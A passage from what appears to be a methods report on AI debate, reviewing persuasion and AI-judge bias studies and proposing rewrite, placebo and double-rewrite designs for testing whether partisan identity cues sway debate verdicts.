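| Elections are not rigged | −0.6 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | −0.3 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | +3.7 |
| Deportations are a good solution | +1.2 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −1.4 |

Only the gains for "elections are rigged" and for opposing vaccine mandates were statistically significant. Matching added about three points on average for the three right-wing positions and subtracted slightly less than one for the three left-wing ones. The overall averages don't show this difference because each mixes left-wing and right-wing positions. The researchers didn't plan this comparison, and with only three issues the difference could easily be due to chance.

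The arguments may also have differed. A Democrat who calls elections rigged may mean gerrymandering, drawing districts to favour one party, while a Republican may mean fraudulent ballots. GPT-4 could choose arguments to suit its role, so readers of matched messages may have seen better reasons as well as more familiar language.

The more useful comparison for the re-judging test is between matched messages and the plain ones GPT-4 wrote without a role, because cleaning a transcript replaces party language with plain language. Matched messages were 1.2 points more persuasive than plain ones when they supported a claim and 1.3 points less persuasive when they opposed it. Neither difference was significant, but the margin of error for each was about two points, so party language could still have helped or hurt by two or three points.

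In-group language may be weak when nobody names the group, and GPT-4 may also have imitated it badly. Readers identified the party it was playing only 46% of the time, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what partisans believe or reduced them to an off-putting stereotype. Still, when the messages supported a claim, those in the reader's own party language beat the consultants' messages by 4.2 points, so they weren't weak in general.

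The design may also explain the 46%. Half of GPT-4's party messages took a position that the party's members usually reject, so a reader who guessed from the position alone would have been right about half the time. Perhaps readers relied more on the position than the language, and guessed "Republican" whenever a message argued for deportation, regardless of the wording.

To choose between these explanations, researchers would need messages that readers can match to a party from the language alone. A newer model could probably write them. The experiment shows that GPT-4's version of party language made little difference on most positions, but not that real party language makes no difference.

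### Arguing from the audience's values

A debater can also appeal to a group through its values. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) reviews experiments on the technique of that name, in which an advocate argues for a policy using the values of people who would normally oppose it. For example, an advocate might tell conservatives that gay Americans are proud patriots, rather than that they deserve equal rights. The technique draws on surveys that found liberals care more than conservatives about compassion and fairness, while conservatives care more about loyalty, authority and purity.

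In one experiment, 306 American volunteers read an article in favour of high military spending. Some read that the armed forces help poor people and minorities to overcome disadvantage, and others read that the armed forces unite the country and keep it the greatest in the world. Among liberals, support for the spending was about half a point higher on a five-point scale for those who read about disadvantage. Conservatives' support was much the same whichever version they read.

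These articles differ in their premises as well as their wording. An opponent might rebut the article about disadvantage by showing that poor recruits end up no better off than their neighbours, but that would not rebut the article about national greatness. Feinberg and Willer also found that the article about disadvantage made liberals more likely to believe that the military reduces inequality, and their analysis suggests that this belief explains the extra support. Because those readers responded to an argument, a rewriter who replaced the appeal to fairness with something neutral would be removing the debater's case.

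But the same appeal can also signal which side the speaker is on. In *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko et al., 2016), conservatives responded to patriotic arguments for protecting the environment. Feinberg and Willer report that this was largely because the conservatives thought one of their own was speaking. That can't fully explain why moral reframing works, because Feinberg and Willer also describe an experiment in which an openly Democratic presidential candidate gained conservative support by appealing to patriotism and tradition.

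Some evidence suggests that moral vocabulary does little without a new argument. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* discusses an earlier experiment in which one-sentence statements differed more in phrasing than in content. Liberals moved towards liberal positions whether the wording appealed to their usual values or to conservative ones. If matching someone's moral vocabulary were enough, the conservative wording shouldn't have worked on them.

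Even though moral reframing adds new arguments, its results have been inconsistent. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* tested appeals to loyalty, authority and purity on 705 American adults. None narrowed the political divide over conservation more than an ordinary environmental message did. In *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) ran two studies repeating the work of Wolsko and colleagues and found that appeals to conservative values didn't close the gap between liberals and conservatives.

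*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger experiment with more favourable results. It compared 17 ways of encouraging 31,324 Americans to campaign on climate change, for example by writing to their representatives. An appeal to keep America's "sacred natural monuments" pure was among the most effective, and it had positive effects even among Republicans. Feinberg and Willer helped to design the appeal, so it was probably a good example of the technique. But participants also had to write about whether the country's natural world should be kept pure and sacred, and writing out a reason may persuade people more than reading one.

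In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel (2026) reports that six of ten well-known climate messages shifted several attitudes among 13,544 Americans by one to four percentage points. The effects differed little between parties, which is some evidence against theories that expect a message to work best on the group it targets.

Moral reframing also did badly in the largest test with AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), language models discussed political issues with almost 77,000 British adults, using a strategy chosen at random from eight. Models told to use moral reframing persuaded people significantly less than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The best strategy was to give plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points,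 compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Strategies that produced more factual claims generally persuaded more, so moral appeals may have done badly partly because they replaced facts.

Debaters trained to win may therefore rely more on facts, or on claims that look like facts, than on the judge's values. That would help the re-judging test, because "folks like us" is easier to separate from a statistic than from an appeal to family loyalty. But this may not happen, because the people in these conversations had no opposing debater to dispute the facts, and some questions about values leave few facts to argue over.

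### Loaded terms for the same policy

Partisan markers are easier to study because an experimenter can change a word or two and leave the rest of the sentence alone. Survey researchers have done this for decades, and the effects range from very large to barely noticeable.

One of the best-known examples comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. In the mid-1980s, between a fifth and a quarter of people said that the government spent too little on "welfare", but nearly two thirds said so when the question asked about "assistance to the poor". The terms overlap, but "welfare" suggests particular cash programmes, while "assistance to the poor" could include almost anything and also mentions who receives the help. The difference may therefore reflect both hostility to a word and a reasonable response to a different question.

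The psychologists Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz tested terms with a clearer political divide in an experiment on 2,267 Americans, published in 2011. They asked whether "global warming" or "climate change" was real:

| Respondents | "Global warming" is real | "Climate change" is real |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 86.9% | 86.4% |
| Republicans | 44.0% | 60.2% |

Changing the term from "global warming" to "climate change" raised agreement among Republicans by 16 points, had almost no effect on Democrats, and narrowed the gap between the parties from about 43 points to 26. An experimenter who tested only Democrats would have concluded that the wording didn't matter. But the two terms don't mean quite the same thing, so a Republican can consistently believe that the climate is changing and doubt that it is getting warmer.

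The effect of "death tax" seems to be much smaller. In a 2003 poll by NPR, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard's Kennedy School, support for abolishing the estate tax was only a few percentage points higher when the question used that name. People may already have disliked the tax under either name, or years of campaigning may have made both names familiar. Experimenters can't assume that a notorious phrase has a large effect.

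All these survey respondents answered a short question without hearing any arguments. A debate judge learns much more about the policy, so loaded terms may lose influence, as party labels did in Bullock's experiments with long articles. But a debater can repeat "death tax" in every turn, which might give the term more influence than a single use in a survey question. Nobody appears to have varied a loaded term throughout an AI debate while keeping everything else fixed. Doing so would take little work, although the replacement term might not be neutral either.

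### Separating the argument from its presentation

In-group language is harder to change than a single phrase because it runs through whole paragraphs, and a person who rewrites those paragraphs by hand will probably change their tone as well. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that language models can help because they can produce many versions of an argument in a consistent tone, style and format.

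The experiments, on immigration and on teachers' political views in schools, each had more than 1,800 American participants. GPT-4 argued against each participant's opinion through a general message, a message tailored to the participant, a conversation in which it gave direct arguments, or a conversation in which it drew out the participant's own reasons for changing position. GPT-4 gave no explicit sign of belonging to a group.

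Argyle and colleagues then checked whether they had changed the presentation without changing the argument. They converted everything GPT-4 had written for each participant into a list of 1,024 numbers representing its meaning, and plotted these lists so that similar texts appeared close together. The four approaches formed separate clusters. Next, they had GPT-4o summarise the main argument of each text in one sentence, and plotted the summaries. This time the approaches overlapped heavily, while liberal and conservative arguments mostly stayed apart. So the approaches presented much the same arguments in different ways.

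An experimenter could use this check on a cleaned transcript, since summaries of the cleaned and original versions should match. But a one-sentence summary leaves out a lot. "The estate tax harms families" summarises the example turn in this report's first section fairly well whether or not the rewriter has deleted the farm. Summarising each claim separately would catch more of these changes.

Most of the approaches shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and tailoring brought no clear benefit over the general message. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points. Participants also saw many different wordings of each approach, so the result doesn't depend on how well any one text was written. Tailoring a message isn't the same as using in-group language, but here too, fitting a message to its reader achieved less than theories of persuasion predict.

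Rewriting can also favour one group of judges by accident. In *Improving Argument Effectiveness Across Ideologies using Instruction-tuned Large Language Models* (El Baff, Al Khatib and colleagues, 2024), models rewrote arguments from Debate.org that had failed to persuade liberals or conservatives. Evaluators clearly preferred the rewritten versions, and the models seemed to naturally make arguments more effective for liberals. If that also happens when a model removes identity cues from a debate, left-leaning judges could change their verdicts because the prose now suits them better, even if the cues never affected them.

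### Rewriting one side of an AI debate

The closest test in AI debate, a detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, used no political language. It changed how one debater argued and left the other debater's turns alone. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, so there was a correct answer to compare with the verdicts.

In each six-turn debate, both sides described the case, then made their arguments, then replied to each other. For each of four stories, the researchers produced one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones, for a total of 68. Each altered debate applied one of four styles to one side, with two versions for each combination of style and side. Only that side's arguments and replies changed.

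Applying each style to both sides separates its effect from the advantage of being right. Call the debaters A and B. The researchers estimated how often A would win when A's turns had the new style and how often A would win when B's turns had it:

> shift = ½ × (A's share when A is rewritten − A's share when B is rewritten)

If A wins 58.6% of verdicts in the first case and 41.4% in the second, the shift is 8.6 percentage points. That was the size of the actual result, with a 95% range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The results for the separate styles were much less certain:

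| Style given to one side | Shift towards that side | 95% range | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on early information | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | Where the information appeared |
| Faulty reasoning | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | The logic of the argument |
| Technical language | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | Nothing by design |
| Greater length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | An extra supporting reason |

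No style had a statistically significant effect by itself. Technical language was the only style meant to change just the vocabulary, and the range for its effect runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. So the experiment is good evidence that the way a debater argues can influence judges even when an opponent replies, but much weaker evidence that wording alone can.

Liu and colleagues tested each altered debate on six AI judges before showing it to people. They kept it only if at least one judge changed its verdict towards the altered side and none changed in the other direction. Otherwise, they had a model rewrite it. The result isn't circular, because the 369 human judges could still have ignored the changes. However, the 8.6 points measure the effect of changes chosen for their influence, and ordinary differences in style would probably have a smaller effect. Training a debater to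 win would also select for influential wording, though.

The 88 people who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the technique may have helped them resist it, but the difference doesn't show this, because they identified the altered side after giving their verdict. People who had already rejected one side may have been quicker to accuse it of manipulation.

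The order of speakers appeared to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the 22-point difference might only mean that the stories where it spoke first were easier. An experiment that re-judges political debates could avoid this problem by running each debate in both orders.

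Leaving the opponent's turns unchanged caused another problem, because they answered the original arguments. The altered side may therefore have seemed to make points that nobody rebutted. A cleaned transcript can have the same problem. If A's "death tax" becomes "the estate tax" but B still objects to "that ugly phrase", B appears to be objecting to a neutral term. To avoid this, the rewriter has to edit both sides together.

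With those repairs, the design would work well for political language. A model could write each debate in neutral terms, then add in-group language to A's turns in some copies and to B's in others, without changing the facts or adding reasons. Judges from both parties would each read one copy. The experiment would need many more judges. With 369, the margin of error was nearly six points, and reducing it to two would take about 3,000.

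## Measuring what else the rewrite changes

A language model asked to delete "Republican" from a transcript may also fix a typo, join two short sentences, or turn "forces heirs to sell" into "may lead some heirs to sell". This rewrite error would average out over many debates if it were random, but language models tend to make the same kinds of change repeatedly.

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked models to improve student essays and other argumentative texts, then measured 57 features of the results. The models lengthened one set of very short texts by about 40% and shortened every other set, by between 5% and 37% on average. They mostly merged sentences, seldom adding or deleting whole ones, and made the tone more neutral. One model, Llama 3.1, often put headings over paragraphs and sometimes turned arguments into bullet points. Two reviewers who didn't know which version was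 which preferred the rewritten one 79% of the time, though they agreed with each other on only about two thirds of the texts.

A model told to remove only identity cues should change less than this. Rewriting both sides of the debate also gives some protection, because neither side gains if the model improves both equally. But two debaters seldom write equally well or equally fiercely. A debater who says the estate tax "robs grieving families" could lose more from a rewrite that softens the language than an opponent who cites revenue figures.

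LLMs seem to soften the arguments they rewrite. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a 70% shift from taking a side to staying neutral in essays that people wrote with extensive AI help. In the same project, several models edited 86 essays that people had written before ChatGPT existed, and all the models moved the essays in the same direction. This is a problem for Fong and Grimmer's remedy of using many versions of each text, because averaging can't remove a mistake that every rewriter makes.

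### How judges respond to style

This matters because style can affect judges' verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five AI judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and bullet points. Other pairs compared an answer with a version of it nearly three times as long. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer answer minus the share for the other answer, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the markdown or longer one.

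| AI judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who judged 30 of the markdown pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average. So a rewriter that puts one debater's case into bullet points could sway most of these AI judges and hardly affect human ones. An experimenter can prevent this by stripping the formatting from every version. Length is harder to control for, because it affects the judges differently. Shortening a debater's turns by a fifth would probably hurt that debater with Llama and might help with Claude. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may respond differently, which is a reason to test the judge one plans to use.

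Changing only the grammar of a statement can affect how much a model agrees with it. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) changed the construction of 239 policy statements from websites that help voters choose a party, while trying to keep their meaning. A similar change would turn "Congress should abolish the estate tax" into "It is the estate tax that Congress should abolish". Four small open-weight models then rated their agreement from 1 to 7, thirty times for each wording. For the smaller of two Gemma models, the typical difference between wordings was 0.6 to 1.2 points, depending on the construction. For the larger one it was 0.5 to 0.9, and for the larger of two Qwen models it was smaller still.

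Some of that may be reasonable. "It is the estate tax that Congress should abolish" suggests that somebody wanted to abolish a different tax, so the meaning isn't quite the same. But replacing a verb with a phrase, as in "make a request" for "request", doesn't add a suggestion like that. This change had the smallest effect of the four constructions, but it still moved three of the four models' ratings by half a point or more.

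Experiments that restyle whole answers give conflicting results. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, studied AI judges that favour their own writing. They measured how much more often a judge chose its own answer than a panel of other strong models did. They then had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in one style, and measured again:

| Judge | Style after rewriting | Excess before | Excess after |
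|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

This is a small re-judging test in which the identity cue is a model's own style. The excess may have shrunk because the judges could no longer recognise their own work. But DeepSeek-V3 may also have made the two answers more alike in quality, which would push every judge towards an even split and shrink the excess whether or not judges recognised their own work. Chen and colleagues compared only the originals with the restyled answers, so we can't tell from their figures which happened.

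Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, found that style explained very little of an AI judge's error. They took 72 answers by secondary school students that the judge had marked at least two points away from the expert's mark, and had a model rewrite each in a standard format, keeping the reasoning the same. The judge was still at least two points off on 88.9% of them. Some of the small improvement may be due to chance, since a few of a judge's least accurate marks can be expected to improve when it marks the same answers again.

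Those judges had a marking scheme that listed the marks for each step. Judging a debate about inheritance tax is much closer to the task in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, which was to choose the more helpful of two answers to an open-ended request. So it would be unwise to assume that style won't matter in such a debate.

### Smaller edits and placebo rewrites

The simplest precaution is to let the model change less. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of AI judges, relies on rewrites that alter one irrelevant feature of a text. Its prompt for shortening restaurant reviews includes the instruction "Keep every fact, number, name and claim", and other limits cover length and the share of words that must stay the same. A prompt for removing identity cues from debates would have to relax the rule about names. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a narrower procedure,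 in which a model first quotes the short passages that show the feature and an editor then changes those passages. The editor must preserve everything else as closely as possible, including errors. The rule about errors is worth copying because a model that sees a mistake will usually correct it.

Removing many identity cues doesn't require a language model. A program can replace "death tax" with "the estate tax" everywhere and change nothing else. The main reason to use a model is to remove in-group language.

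Even with careful instructions, the experimenter needs a placebo rewrite, which keeps the cues, to measure how much the rewriting itself changed the verdicts. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how a test without one can misleadingly suggest a serious bias. They changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

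Yang and colleagues then repeated an earlier study of AI medical advice with two Llama models and four kinds of edit, such as swapping the patient's gender or adding expressive words like "really". In 120 statistical tests comparing the edits with a paraphrase, they found only five significant effects, all for expressive language and the smaller model.

The same experiment shows that an AI judge's disagreement with itself on repeated readings isn't a good enough baseline. When Yang and colleagues used that baseline, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed more change than randomness could explain. In 12 of those 14, the excess disappeared when they used paraphrases as the baseline instead. So an AI judge that changes its verdict more often between versions of a transcript than between readings of the same version may only be reacting to new wording.

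The placebo must change about as much text as the cleaning does. On one of the medical questions, the smaller Llama model changed its answer 6% of the time when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and 14% of the time when it altered 60%. In the estate tax speech from the start, cleaning replaces or deletes eight of the 54 words, about 15%. A fair placebo would leave those eight words alone and change about eight others.

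A placebo rewrite changes words other than the identity cues, which is hard to do without also changing the argument. Yang and colleagues warn that paraphrases can alter meaning. A placebo that does so is too strict a comparison, because a real effect of the cues could look no bigger than the effect of rewriting. A null result against a placebo therefore doesn't show that the cues had no effect.

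A placebo comparison can still detect real effects. Yang and colleagues asked a Qwen model whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the model's odds for "professor" by about 40%, far more than paraphrasing could explain. But swapping the gender changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because the model usually gave one answer a very high probability. When an AI judge's probabilities are available, they are worth using alongside its verdicts.

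### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) has a different solution. It studies what affects the scores that reward models give to answers, which developers use to train other AI models. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each text to remove a feature, then rewrite the result to put the feature back. They compared the two rewritten versions and left out the original. If GPT-4o fixes typos every time it rewrites, neither version has typos, so typos can't explain a difference in their scores.

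For texts that had the feature to begin with, their estimate is

> estimate = (1/n) × Σ [R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))]

y is an original text, and n is the number of original texts. Re(y, 0) is the text after the model removes the feature, and Re(Re(y, 0), 1) is that version after the model puts the feature back. R is the score, which in a debate could be the share of judges who choose side A or the score an AI judge gives A's case.

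To see why this can work, split the score into two parts. Let f be the part that depends on the cue and on everything the rewriter never touches, such as the topic. Let g be the part that depends on things the rewriter may change by accident, such as typos or length. Write e₀ for the state of those things in the original, e₁ after removing the cue and e₂ after restoring it. Then

> original = f(cue) + g(e₀)
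>
> cleaned = f(no cue) + g(e₁)
>
> restored = f(cue) + g(e₂)

and the two possible comparisons are

> original − cleaned = f(cue) − f(no cue) + [g(e₀) − g(e₁)]
>
> restored − cleaned = f(cue) − f(no cue) + [g(e₂) − g(e₁)]

The part in square brackets is the error. When a rewrite is compared with the original, the error is the full effect of the rewriter's accidental changes, and adding more texts won't remove it. When rewrites are compared with each other, the error averages to zero under two assumptions. The first is that the accidental changes follow the same pattern whether the model is removing the cue or adding it. The second is that the two parts of the score add up, so that a typo lowers the score by the same amount with or without the cue. Reber and colleagues proved that their estimate is right on average if both assumptions hold. They offer the proof only to show that the method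 can work, and don't argue that the assumptions are always true.

They tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that did. In one example, 30% of the words had typos and the reward model scored the review −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening from "It was great" to "Great", and also corrected the spelling without being asked. The score rose to −5.6 and stayed there when GPT-4o restored "It was".

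Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly implies a large penalty for starting with a vowel. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero. Across the full set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate fell further below zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

A single rewrite isn't always so misleading. Another test measured whether a review's length affected a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Both methods estimated an effect near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted as the researchers strengthened the correlation between length and positivity. The error is large when the rewriter changes something that affects the judge's decision and is more common in texts with the cue. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

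### Why identity cues are a harder case

Identity cues are often related to tone, unlike whether a review starts with a vowel. When a model removes "Folks like us know", it will tend to calm the sentence around it, and when it adds such a phrase, it will tend to make the sentence more forceful. These accidental changes run in opposite directions, which breaks the assumption that they follow one pattern.

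An invented example shows how that can make double rewriting worse than single rewriting. Side A wins 58% of verdicts on the originals, and removing only the cues would lower this to 52%, so their true effect is six points. But the model also softens A's claims, which lowers A's share by another two points, to 50%. When the model puts the cues back, it makes A's claims more forceful than they were originally, and A wins 60%. The estimated effect of the cues is then eight points if the cleaned version is compared with the original, and ten if it is compared with the restored version.

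Errors can also build up over repeated rewrites. A model that cuts a tenth of the text each time would shorten a 1,000-word debate to 900 words and then to 810. The restored version would be shorter than the cleaned one, and a judge who prefers longer text would score it lower. To check for this, an experimenter can apply the placebo rewrite twice. If judges treat the single and double rewrites alike, the second pass probably does little extra harm.

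The additivity assumption is also doubtful. In Cohen's experiment with the job-training scheme, a party label lowered students' ratings of vague arguments but not of scientific evidence. If cleaning makes A's arguments vaguer, restoring the label will affect them more than it affected the originals. The effect of a cue in percentage points also depends on where the audience starts. If a cue multiplies the odds by the same amount for every audience, one that moves an evenly divided audience from 50% to 60% would move an audience already at 90% to only about 93%. Asking judges for a score on a long scale helps with this.

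The cue itself may also change when a second rewrite restores it. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o make a sentence about vegetables negative and then positive again, "popular choices" became "unpopular choices" and then "unique and exciting options!" In a debate, "Republican senators" might become "some senators" and then "conservative leaders", which is a different source. The model can also add a feature where it doesn't belong. After two rewrites for sentiment, a neutral question about folding clothes became one about whether they should be "frustratingly square".

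Keeping a list of every deleted phrase and its position solves much of this. A program can then put "Republican" and "death tax" back exactly where they were, so the restored and cleaned versions differ only in those phrases. But even a perfect restoration can't separate the effect of a cue from the effect of anything that is always added or removed with it. For example, "Republican senators" reveals a party, but it is also more precise than "senators". To separate these effects, the experimenter needs another version with a different label that is equally precise.

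### Five versions of the same debates

In the earlier invented example, A's transcripts were full of left-wing cues, and removing them brought the judgments of left-leaning and right-leaning judges closer together. The experimenter adds three versions: a placebo rewrite, one with the original cues restored, and one with right-wing cues instead. A model makes the last two from the cleaned transcript. Equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning judges read each version, and each judge reads only one.

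| Version | Left-leaning judges choosing A | Right-leaning judges choosing A | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 35% | 35 points |
| Placebo rewrite | 67% | 38% | 29 points |
| Cues restored | 68% | 37% | 31 points |
| Cleaned | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Cues of the opposite side | 54% | 51% | 3 points |

As before, the average over both groups stays at 52.5% throughout. These are the differences between versions:

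| Comparison | Left-leaning judges | Right-leaning judges | Difference in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original − cleaned | +10 | −10 | 20 points |
| Original − placebo | +3 | −3 | 6 points |
| Placebo − cleaned | +7 | −7 | 14 points |
| Restored − cleaned | +8 | −8 | 16 points |
| Original − restored | +2 | −2 | 4 points |
| Restored − opposite side | +14 | −14 | 28 points |

The original and the placebo have the same cues, so the six-point difference between them comes from rewriting alone. Perhaps the model dulled A's language, which left-leaning judges had liked and right-leaning judges had not. If so, six of the 20 points that seemed to come from removing the cues are rewrite error. If the placebo changed about as much text as the cleaning did, general polishing can't explain the other 14.

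Restoring the cues widens the distance between the groups from 15 points to 31, four short of where it started. This rules out the possibility that the cleaning had simply wrecked the arguments and left judges guessing, because putting the party names back wouldn't repair a garbled transcript. The remaining four points may reflect damage that can't be undone, or the restored cues may have been weaker than the originals.

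The version with opposite cues rules out the explanation that adding any cues makes prose more forceful and only left-leaning judges like forceful prose. It went through the same two steps as the restored version, and its labels are just as precise, with "Republican senators" where the original has "Democratic senators". If force or precision were responsible, the two versions would get similar results. Instead, they are 28 points apart, and right-wing cues made A less popular with left-leaning judges than no cues did. The effect must therefore depend on which side the cues point to.

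The 28 points combine the effect of adding left-wing cues to the cleaned text (16 points) with the effect of adding right-wing ones (12), so they don't measure the effect of the original cues alone. The right-wing cues are attached to a left-wing position, and a mismatch like this seemed to change the effect of labels in Cohen's and Loi's experiments. The swapped version also contains false statements if the senators it mentions are real and never took that position. Using invented organisations avoids this, but then every version, including the original, has to use them.

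These comparisons need many judges. With 770 per version, each difference in distance has a margin of error of about 10 points, so differences of 14, 16 and 28 points would be clear, but the placebo's six points could be chance. Reducing the margin to six points would take about 2,100 judges per version, or more than 10,000 in all. That is easy with an AI judge. An experimenter using human judges on a budget might drop the restored version if a program did the cleaning, since there would be little accidental damage to cancel.

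None of these comparisons separates the identity effect from the evidence effect. For one group of judges, the results follow roughly this pattern:

> share choosing A = base + c × (identity effect + evidence effect) + rewrite error

In the original, the placebo and the restored version, c is 1. It is 0 in the cleaned version and about −1 in the version with opposite cues. The loyalty and trust effects are both multiplied by c, so subtracting one version from another gives only their sum. The left-leaning judges' eight-point gap between the cleaned and restored versions could come entirely from loyalty, entirely from trust in sources that have earned it, or from any mixture of the two. The extra versions make it much more certain that the cues caused the gap, but they don't help explain why. To find out, the experimenter would need to change what a cue tells the judge, for example with the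 coin toss between two signatures.

### Checking that the arguments survived

All these comparisons are more credible if the rewriting preserves the arguments. Chen and colleagues checked this by plotting the meaning of their answers before and after restyling, much as Argyle and colleagues did, and the two sets of points overlapped heavily. This is some evidence that the general subject matter stayed the same, but a plot of whole answers could look much the same even if the rewriter had dropped one example or changed "can force" to "forces".

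Matching claims one by one is more work and far more informative. A checker lists every claim in the original speech and looks for it in the cleaned one, noting whether it is still there and equally strong. For the estate tax speech, the list would look like this:

| Claim in the original | In the cleaned version |
|---|---|
| Republican senators say that the tax can force heirs to sell a farm | Weaker, because it says only "some senators" |
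| People like the speaker know that what parents build belongs to their children | Still there, but now a bare assertion |
| The family already paid income tax on the money | Unchanged |
| Taxing it again is unfair | Unchanged |
| Congress should abolish the tax | Unchanged |

The checker then works in the other direction, from the cleaned version to the original, to catch anything the model has added. Ideally the checker doesn't know which text is the original, though the cues will often reveal this.

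People checking whether a rewrite changed any claims won't always agree. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) describes tests in which models polished scientific claims, for example by correcting the grammar. Annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon, but they disagreed about which claims had changed. If a single checker finds no changes, that is therefore weak evidence that there were none. It is safer to use several checkers, set aside every debate in which any of them found a lost or altered claim, and calculate the gap again. If the gap stays about the same, lost arguments probably didn't cause it. If it shrinks, lost arguments may have caused part of it, but it may also have shrunk because many of the strongest cues were in the debates set aside, since the debates with the most in-group language are the hardest to rewrite.

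The rewrite can also keep a claim intact but make it less convincing, so the experimenter needs readers to rate how strong the arguments are. Having them rate the original and the cleaned version can't isolate the effect of the rewriting, because the original still has its identity cues and any difference in the ratings could come from those instead.

The ratings are useful only for comparing versions with the same cues. One suitable pair is the original and the placebo rewrite. Another is the model's cleaned transcript and a rougher version in which a person has only crossed out the marked cues. Each reader should see one version, without knowing how it was made, and there should be enough readers from both political sides to report the two groups separately. El Baff and colleagues found that models tended to make arguments more effective for liberals. If left-leaning readers rate the cleaned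 transcript above the crossed-out version and right-leaning readers don't, the rewriter has given A an advantage with only one group, and an average over all readers would understate that advantage by half.

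## Whether identity can be removed without changing the argument

Even a rewriter that made no accidental changes would run into two problems. Judges may still work out a debater's side from what remains in the cleaned transcript. Some of the words that reveal a side are also part of the debater's case, so removing them weakens the case. Solving one problem tends to make the other worse, because the surest way to hide a debater's side is to delete more of what the debater wrote.

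### Guessing the side from a cleaned transcript

A re-identification test measures how well the cleaning hid each debater's apparent party. People who haven't seen the original read the cleaned transcript and guess which party each debater supports. An AI debater has no party of its own, so the correct answer is the party its original turns suggested.

The share of correct guesses means little without something to compare it with, because a debater's position is already a strong hint. Other guessers should therefore see only the two positions. A further group could see the positions and a plain list of each side's claims, since a debater's choice of arguments is a clue too. Here are some invented results:

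| What guessers see | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Only the positions | 78% |
| The positions and a plain list of claims | 84% |
| The cleaned transcript | 86% |
| The original transcript | 96% |

The cleaning removed 10 of the 12 points that the wording had added to the bare claims, so the 86% does not mean that it failed. A better rewriter could remove only about two more points. The rest comes from the positions and the arguments, which have to stay.

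Real political speech contains many such clues. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, estimated how often each American party used each two-word phrase in Congress between 1873 and 2016. By their estimate, a listener who knew these frequencies and heard one minute of speech would have guessed the speaker's party correctly 54% of the time in 1873–75, 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09. Most of the recent rise came from the parties using different words for the same topic, such as "death tax" and "estate tax", rather than talking about different topics.

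One minute of speech contained about 33 of the counted phrases, so even very weak clues could add up. If every phrase raised the odds of the right party by just 3%, 33 of them would raise even odds to about 2.65 to 1, a probability of 73%. A rewriter with a list of well-known partisan phrases would miss most clues this small. The list would also go out of date, since phrases can change sides. "Tax relief" and "minimum wage" both switched between the parties before becoming strong signs of one of them. Some clues can't be removed at all without changing the argument, because the phrase is part of it, as when a member of Congress keeps warning of a "tax increase."

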